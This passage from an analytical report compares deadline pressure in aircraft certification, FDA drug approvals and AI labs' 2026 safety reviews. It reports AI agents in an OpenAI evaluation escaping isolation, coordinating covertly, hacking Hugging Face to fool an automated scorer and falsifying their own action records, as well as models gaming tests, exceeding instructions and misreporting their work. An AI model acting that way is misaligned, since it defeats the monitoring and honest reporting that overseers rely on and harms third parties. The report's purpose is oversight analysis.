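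The FAA accepted all 14 of the Inspector General's recommendations, but gave itself until the end of 2025 to carry out some of them so that it could coordinate with foreign regulators. A page on the FAA's website, last changed in December 2019, described the MAX's differences from its predecessor as "minor", although the FAA had called the aircraft a "significant product level change" in 2012.

In February 2021 the FAA also made Boeing pay $5.4 million for missing targets in an earlier settlement, and $1.2 million to settle two cases involving pressure on employees who represented the agency. These sums are small beside the more than $20 billion that the crashes and grounding cost the company. Boeing already had a very strong financial reason to build a safe aircraft, but in individual meetings the certain cost of more training outweighed the risk of a crash, which seemed very unlikely.

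Congress passed a reform law in December 2020. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA must now approve each person who acts for it inside a company and assign its own advisers to supervise them. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. This last rule would have applied to the four-second assumption if it had existed in 2016. By November 2021, the FAA had missed several of the law's deadlines, including one for reviewing whether it had enough engineers.

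An FAA check also has to be free from the company's influence. In a separate investigation under the previous chairman, Roger Wicker, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The tests took place before the MAX returned to service. An expert panel required by the reform law later reviewed delegation at Boeing. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

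### The return of delegation

MCAS was a design fault, but the FAA also took over the approval of each finished aircraft. It began issuing every airworthiness certificate for the MAX itself in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems.

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in mid-flight. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. By then the FAA had taken the final check away from Boeing and was issuing all MAX airworthiness certificates itself, but this did not keep a dangerous aircraft out of service. The FAA responded to the accident by limiting MAX production to 38 a month.

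*FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks making the final checks from September 2025. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue the certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from the following week. It explained that both sides had been reporting similar findings.

That comparison is useful because it would probably have shown if Boeing's inspectors were overlooking many ordinary defects, but it is much less informative about rare, dangerous ones. If Boeing finished 42 MAXs a month during those ten months, a figure between the FAA's limits at the start and end of the period, its own inspectors would have checked about 210. Even if they missed no dangerous defect in any of them, the formula used for Challenger would rule out only miss rates above about 1.4%, or one aircraft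 in 70. The two groups could also agree because they were missing the same defects; FAA staff had, after all, cleared the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, argued that its inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production. The door-plug accident supports this argument, since a missing bolt is easier to notice while workers are installing the panel than after they have finished the cabin wall. But the benefit depends on the FAA moving its inspectors to the factory floor. They will have more to watch there, because by the summer of 2026 the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 planes a month.

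The July decision did not approve any new designs. *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10* (Ostrower, 2026) describes the last steps in approving one: the FAA and Boeing hold a board meeting, Boeing sends a statement that the project is complete, and the parties sign. The smallest version, the MAX 7, received its type certificate on 3 August 2026. The FAA approved the largest, the MAX 10, in October. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the MAX 10 approval also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet.

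Boeing had a strong commercial interest in getting the MAX 10 certified. The company reported 1,555 orders, according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*, and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects the first deliveries in 2027. Despite these orders, the FAA approved the aircraft years later than Boeing had hoped. However, the Department of Transportation OIG still lists as open its 2021 recommendation to update the Changed Product Rule, which governs how the FAA approves variants of older aircraft.

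## Drug approvals made just before a deadline

Investigators spent years on the Challenger launch and the certification of the 737 MAX because people had died. Nobody holds a public inquiry into a hurried review that turned out fine. This is a serious objection to drawing lessons from disasters. If nine in ten large engineering projects are under deadline pressure, about nine in ten disasters would happen on such projects even if the pressure did no harm.

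The reports are still good evidence of how a deadline can do damage, because investigators could trace its effects through particular meetings and memos. But they don't show how often this happens. Estimating that requires many similar decisions, some hurried and some not, with outcomes recorded whether or not anything went wrong. Drug approvals in the United States come close to providing this.

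### A clock for drug reviews

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Critics had long complained that the agency was too slow, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to finish nine in ten reviews by a target date. The target was six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, which was cut to ten months in 1997. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress More Likely To*.

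Missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees and would be obvious immediately, while the harm from a bad approval might take years to appear. Once a review had run past its target date, finishing it quickly no longer helped the agency meet its goal. If these incentives mattered, approvals should have clustered just before the target date.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 and shows that they clustered near review targets. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before 1992, approvals had been relatively infrequent in the sixth month. Approvals of standard drugs peaked at 12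 months, and the peak moved to ten months when the target did, although approvals did not fall off as clearly afterwards. This pattern is hard to explain except by the target dates.

### What happened to the drugs afterwards

In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, first reported that drugs approved shortly before the target date were more likely to have safety problems once they were on sale.

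The 2012 study repeated the comparison over a longer period, with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It counted an approval as "just before the deadline" if it came in the month of the target date or the month before. The researchers then looked for four signs that the FDA or the manufacturer had needed to correct something: a company withdrawing the drug for safety reasons, the FDA adding a black-box warning (the most serious kind it puts on a label), a safety alert, or a company discontinuing one of the drug's dosage forms. The last may only mean that the dosage form sold badly.

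Carpenter and colleagues reported most of their results as odds ratios. The odds of withdrawal are the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number that stayed on the market, so an odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high for the deadline drugs. The odds ratio was 6.9 for withdrawals, 3.3 for new black-box warnings, and 1.5 for discontinued dosage forms, though the last could easily have been chance. Deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts.

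### The FDA's own count

FDA officials disputed the data as soon as the 2008 article appeared. They also said they had recently allowed managers to miss a target date if necessary, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. The FDA then published its own list of 314 drugs it had received between 1993 and 2004, along with any withdrawals and new black-box warnings through the end of 2007.

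By this count, the FDA had approved 88 of the drugs in the last two months before the target date. Companies later withdrew five of these (5.7%) and six of the other 226 (2.7%). Ten of the deadline drugs (11.4%) and 19 of the others (8.4%) received new black-box warnings. Both differences are in the same direction as Carpenter's, but neither is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, a gap in withdrawals this large would still occur about one time in five.

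The table compares the two sets of odds ratios. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the published standard errors and counts.

| After approval | Carpenter and colleagues | FDA count |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) | 2.2 (0.7 to 7.4) |
| New black-box warning | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) | 1.4 (0.6 to 3.1) |
| Dosage form discontinued | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) | not counted |

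The ranges are wide because so few drugs were withdrawn or received new warnings. One of the five withdrawn deadline drugs was Raxar, an antibiotic that the FDA approved days before its target date. If the agency had approved it a little late, the comparison would have been four withdrawals among 87 deadline drugs against seven among 227 others, or 4.6% against 3.1%. Two of the ten deadline drugs with new warnings were versions of the antibiotic Trovan that the FDA approved on the same day. Two others, the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos, received their warnings on the same day.

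The FDA's count is likewise too small to show that deadlines are harmless. Even if approval under a deadline doubled the rate of withdrawals, a sample of this size would give a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

The highest estimate, an odds ratio of 6.9, looks doubtful. Using the FDA's withdrawal rate for the other drugs as a baseline, it would mean about 14 withdrawals among the 88 deadline drugs, but there were five. The comparison is rough, because the 2012 estimate comes from a model that adjusts for disease and other differences and covers a slightly later period, but the gap is large.

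### Were the deadline drugs simply harder to judge?

A difference between the two groups might also arise because reviewers decide the easy applications early and keep working on the difficult ones until the deadline. Drugs that are difficult to judge may also be more dangerous, in which case the deadline drugs would have had more problems even if nobody had rushed.

Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. First they adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the drug's priority status, how many earlier drugs treated the same disease and how many approvals the company already had. Then they compared deadline drugs with matched drugs approved at other times. The association with safety problems generally remained, though its strength varied with the method.

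This accounts for difficulties recorded in a database, but not for a reviewer's unease about an odd result in one trial. The researchers acknowledged that a study of this kind cannot eliminate such hidden differences.

But the hardest cases often overrun the target and so count in the comparison group. On the FDA's list, four of the six withdrawn drugs in that group had needed more than one round of review, as had 16 of the 19 that received new warnings. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 260 drugs and found that the FDA's first safety action came much sooner for those whose review had taken more than 400 days. Hard cases may therefore have added problems to both groups, and it isn't obvious which group they affected more.

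In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they did not have enough time to debate applications, and the inspectors described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". The label sets out the dose, the warnings and who should not take the drug. A reviewer can be right to approve a drug but still leave out a warning that the FDA has to add later. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often once it had target dates. The evidence that it consulted them least just before the date is weaker, because only one of their two models gave a significant result.

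### Attempts to repeat the finding

FDA officials Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied to the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. They objected that it contained several clear data errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or significant link between time pressure and later safety problems.

Schick and Nardinelli, working with other colleagues, tested this again in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), using the FDA's internal records on 219 drugs. The timing of the approval again predicted neither withdrawals nor black-box warnings. Priority drugs, which get the shorter review, were 3.5 times as likely to receive a new black-box warning. The shorter review may not be the cause, since Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, reports the researchers' explanation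 that these drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk.

The officials concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen most of these problems from the information they had. If so, another two months with the same files would not have helped much, though a reviewer with more time might have asked the company for more information. FDA staff have an interest in defending their agency's reviews, but they also have its complete files, which matters in a dispute about data errors. However, only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn, so their study would also have had trouble detecting a moderate effect.

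Researchers outside the agency did find a link between approvals near a deadline and later safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, whose results a BMJ blog summarizes, followed about 220 new drugs for a median of nearly 12 years and counted 123 withdrawals, black-box warnings and safety announcements. The 52 drugs approved within 60 days of their target date had nearly twice the rate of these events as the others.

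An earlier comparison, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before the 1992 law and those approved after it. But the law also paid for more reviewers, whose work could have offset the harm from rushing. Comparing only drugs approved after the law avoids much of this problem.

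These studies cover many of the same drugs, so they are not independent tests. The bunching of approvals before the target date is well established. The effect on safety is less certain, and if it is real, a doubling of the risk fits the evidence better than a sevenfold increase.

### The December rush

Regulators also seem to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe and Asia. If regulators spread their work evenly, about 8% of approvals would fall in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. In the United States they rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year.

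A formal quota would not explain this pattern, because the FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, and the target dates depend on when each company applied. The three economists think regulators want to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and Europe. The December drugs had even more reports in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month. The American result is only borderline significant once the researchers compare drugs for the same disease approved in the same year.

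Cohen and colleagues had a better test of whether the December drugs were just harder cases. They used application dates to work out when each American drug was due for a decision. Drugs due in December had no more reports of harm than others, so companies were not timing their most dangerous drugs for a lax December review. The drugs that regulators approved in December were also no more novel in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body. Regulators could still have put off difficult decisions until the end of the year for reasons that these measures miss.

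Reports of harm are a crude measure. Doctors, patients and companies submit them on suspicion, many cases go unreported, and widely used drugs attract more reports. The researchers adjusted for how widely Americans used each drug and got similar results. They also estimated the number of deaths, starting from 77 December approvals a year in the United States and Europe and about 1,200 reports for a typical drug. An extra 20% comes to roughly 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. This assumes that the drugs caused all of those deaths and that a less hurried review would have prevented them, so the figure is at best a guide to the possible scale of the problem.

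These counts leave out patients who got a useful drug sooner, some of whom may have lived longer. If regulators are normally too cautious, faster approval could prevent more deaths than it causes. In that case, as Cohen and colleagues argue, relaxing the standard all year would make more sense than relaxing it only in the week before Thanksgiving.

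## Shorter safety tests at OpenAI, 2024–2026

Researchers could study hurried drug approvals because the FDA records when each review starts and ends, but AI companies seldom publish how long they test a model. Most public information about testing times at OpenAI comes from employees and outside testers who talked to journalists.

### From six months to a few days

OpenAI's more recent safety tests are usually compared with those for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports their account.

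OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date chosen by the company's leaders. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

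In April 2025, the Financial Times reported even shorter testing periods. Eight people, some on OpenAI's staff and some from outside, said they had only days to test new models. Testers had less than a week for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. The testers blamed competition. Jikguard also reported complaints that OpenAI sometimes tested a less advanced version than the one it released, or cited an earlier model's results instead of testing the new one.

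METR published its own results for o3 the same month. It said it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple software around it, and that more effort would probably have revealed greater abilities. Its scores were therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what o3 could do. Even so, METR found o3 cheating on some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, a behavior that caused far more trouble a year later.

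Testers complained to Axios in July 2026 about getting days instead of weeks, but they were describing American developers in general and did not name OpenAI. More time would not solve some of their problems. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, received a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

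Most of these accounts are anonymous, and the six months spent testing GPT-4 may have been unusually long, since GPT-4 was a bigger step than many of its successors. But the accounts agree that testing became shorter, and OpenAI did not dispute this in its replies, where it defended the shorter tests.

### The competitor clause

Also in April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

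This has some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, holding back a similar one protects few people. But OpenAI would be judging whether these conditions were met just after a rival's launch, when it has the most to lose by waiting. The clause also ties the minimum standard to the least careful developer. A lift firm with such a rule could accept a stopping distance of 35 centimetres once a competitor had installed lifts that needed 40.

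In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025), Sam Coggins and colleagues examined whether each provision of the framework required, encouraged or merely allowed an action. They found that the framework calls for tests of only a small minority of AI risks and lets OpenAI's chief executive release models with very dangerous capabilities. They analysed what the policy permits and did not predict what OpenAI will do.

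It is unclear whether the clause still stands. OpenAI did not mention it in August 2026 when it described its stricter safety rules.

### What automated tests can replace

OpenAI defends shorter testing mainly by pointing to automation. According to City AM, OpenAI replied that it still put safety first through automated tools and tests of nearly finished models. Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

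Suppose a dangerous capability takes testers 60 days to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up on any day they are still looking. The chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − e^(−t/60), or 95% for six months and 11% for one week. Automated tests would have to search about 26 times as fast to reach 95% in a week.

Testers could easily check for a known danger in less time, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. Automation helps much less if the testers spent most of the 60 days working out what to ask. Testers of later models also started with everything they had learned from GPT-4, so they could reasonably check for the same dangers faster, but finding new dangers in less time is a problem.

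In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Its example was an internal model built to work alone for long periods. After staff began using it, the model got around restrictions in ways the company's tests had not caught, and once published its work outside the company against instructions. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use the model again.

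This is a good argument against simply demanding more weeks of testing, since another month of the same tests might have found nothing. The alternative, limited use under close monitoring, works only if the monitoring actually happens. On the day it published the essay, OpenAI also found evidence that its models had attacked another company during tests that its best monitors did not cover.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

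OpenAI had been measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents, copies of a model that use software tools to work on a task, and tried to isolate each one from the others and from the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into servers at Hugging Face using previously unknown software flaws and login credentials that people had left exposed online.

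Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI had been getting warnings for eight weeks. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared service, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to the evaluation and to the improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Responders took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but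 agents had regained internet access by the next day.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. They repaired the damage without knowing its cause.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. That justifies removing controls that make a model refuse a task, but not leaving out a monitor that only watches. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had monitors that read a model's written reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used the incident to improve its monitoring.

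The test was also faulty. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may have been impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on such tasks and that some tried increasingly risky methods. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools failed, and sometimes earned a reward for it.

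OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. The combination may have been rare, but its parts were already known by July. Agents had been messaging each other and getting onto the internet since May, and METR had caught an OpenAI model gaming its tests in 2025. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing.

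### Was the testing rushed?

California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one side's allegation in a lawsuit. OpenAI's explanation covers monitoring, unknown software flaws and warnings that staff did not pass on, and does not mention a deadline.

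The restart on 7 July looks most like schedule pressure, because it came only two days after responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI was also about to launch its GPT-5.6 series, and one of those models was in the test. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the launch was set for 9 July, weeks late because of US government concerns about cybersecurity.

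However, a different model carried out most of the attack. It was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so it had no launch date to meet. OpenAI has not explained who wanted the tests restarted so soon, or why. It has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, which suggests that the old rules were vague. Testing may have resumed because nobody had to justify restarting it.

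### Six days for the outside investigators

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its limits. OpenAI set the dates that the three researchers could examine. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes were out of scope, so the investigation could not determine whether anyone had rushed.

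The researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. With the extra time, they learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was the name of an agent that had organized hundreds of others. Until their third visit they had thought it was a stage in a joint project.

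About 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents later joined the attack. At one minute per item, one person would need about 146 eight-hour days to read everything. The three people on site had six days, or at most 18 working days between them, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

The investigators also found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check.

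Agents looked for ways to hide the cheating by altering the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. Before the Challenger accident, engineers worried that managers would not hear about a test result, but the O-rings being tested could not alter the result.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that it worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

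### The pause and the withheld model

OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July and shut down the research model over the following days. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

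The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. It had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its framework required a pause, and it stopped while a competitor kept going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it had no need to slow down, and that both companies were expected to go public. OpenAI tightened its rules despite the kind of pressure that the competitor clause seemed to anticipate.

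Under those rules, automated monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the run. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, whereas in June the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI estimates that the safeguards add 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training, so it will be continually tempted to trim them.

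In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes this as a delay, while *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company cancelled the release.

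The announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time for a new model to fail. This is the clearest public case of an OpenAI safety review stopping a release. Outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was, or whether the reviewers would still have stopped the release if there had been no break-in two months earlier and fewer politicians had been watching.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Any company in a hurry to release a withheld model will be tempted to train it this way.

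### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

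The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or how many tests OpenAI ran, and Bonta accuses the company of refusing to provide details. Boone quotes OpenAI's reply that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

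The eight weeks of warnings support Bonta's claim that OpenAI could have acted earlier, and the company concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. The claim about speed needs different evidence, such as what the on-call staff considered on 27 June and who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI has not published either, though a court could order it to hand over the records.

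## Anthropic's release reviews in 2026

Outsiders learned about hurried testing at OpenAI mainly from leaks and a lawsuit. Most of the evidence about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes from its own system cards, several of which describe weaknesses in the company's reviews.

Haiku is the smallest Claude model, followed by Sonnet and Opus. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a more capable class called Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, according to jc-aiwiki, which dates both to 9 June.

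| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | |
| Mythos Preview (selected partners only) | 7 April | 61 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 42 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 12 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | 21 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 24 |

Anthropic also released Sonnet 4.6 during the 61 days between the releases in the first two rows. From Mythos Preview to Opus 5, it published six system cards in 108 days, about one every three weeks. By early October it had added Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The research group Epoch AI dates Fable 5.2 to 9 November.

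A review can last longer than the three-week gap between releases, because Anthropic tests each model throughout its training and can work on several at once. Its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the release, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). But if the same experts judge every model, frequent releases leave them less time for each.

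### How Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, three teams test the model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and AI research, and summarize their findings in a report. The Alignment Stress Testing team then looks for faults in that report. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, receive both the report and the criticism and decide which safeguards the model needs. Few of the organizations in the earlier cases had a team whose job was to object. But Anthropic employs the members of this team, and one of the two people who decide also runs the company.

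The hardest question was whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If it could, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, would have required the company to show that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

Anthropic had a set of short research tasks for ruling out that a model could do a researcher's whole job. A model that fails these tasks clearly can't do the job, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental software around it. These results didn't show that the model could handle weeks of loosely defined work, but Anthropic had lost its best evidence that the model couldn't.

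The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. At first, eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and found that each had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with those improvements.

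There was good reason to ask, because several of the five had given answers that seemed to contradict each other. But Anthropic describes no similar check on the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite direction. If the lift firm had remeasured only the stops that came out over 30 centimetres, some of those readings would probably have improved, and the others could not have got worse because they would not have been measured again.

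Anthropic also published the first answers, but on page 186, while its statement that none of the 16 thought so is on page 14. For Mythos Preview, it surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance of this within three months. Anthropic suspected these numbers would also fall after a conversation, but this time it did not talk to the respondents.

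Anthropic called its case for Opus 4.6 "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it wrote a sabotage risk report, which is much like a safety case and covers the danger of the model secretly working against people's interests. It published the report on 10 February, five days after the launch, so outsiders could not question the argument before the model was on sale.

An earlier pilot took much longer. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence for a similar report on 20 August 2025 and finished the report 67 days later, on 26 October, with a review by METR (Anthropic, 2025). No release depended on the pilot, so it had no launch deadline.

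### A model that helped to test itself

Anthropic disclosed in the same card that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The test results may well be accurate, but a reviewer who doubted the model could not rely on them to resolve that doubt, because the model had helped produce them.

Anthropic thought the risk was small because it believes models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no sign of such goals in Opus 4.6. That finding is partly circular, because some of the evidence came from tests the model had helped repair. Outside organizations, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model, so the argument does not depend entirely on Anthropic's own software.

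Using Claude in this way can also improve the tests. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its AI research tests, Claude found that Opus 4.6 kept breaking the rules of a code-speedup task. People had previously discovered this problem by reading transcripts.

Anthropic warned that when timelines are short, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". An honest mistake in such a change could distort a result as badly as a hidden plot by the model. Mistakes did get through before the release. In a later version of the card, Anthropic reported that it had rerun 11 test problems after removing leaks, and the model solved only eight of them.

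### Changes to the thresholds

Anthropic adopted the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* dates it to the 24th, the day staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. The old policy required the company to decide whether each model had crossed a threshold that called for a higher "AI Safety Level". The company still has to address its thresholds, but it now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk, which it publishes in regular Risk Reports. With each new model, it explains what has changed since the last report.

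The Opus 4.6 card helps explain why Anthropic wanted this. In it, the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the thresholds, partly because they were hard to measure. An overall judgement can also take account of how well the safeguards work, which matters more to the public than exactly when a model crosses a threshold.

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on a later card, points out the drawback that more of the important decisions now depend on researchers' opinions. Anthropic acknowledges this. Its main reason for thinking that Mythos Preview could not dramatically speed up AI research was the Responsible Scaling Officer's impression from talking to employees and watching their work. It admitted that the basis for that impression was hard to show to anyone else. Rasmussen wanted a boundary that people working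 near it could see. Outsiders can check a score against a fixed limit much more easily than they can check an impression.

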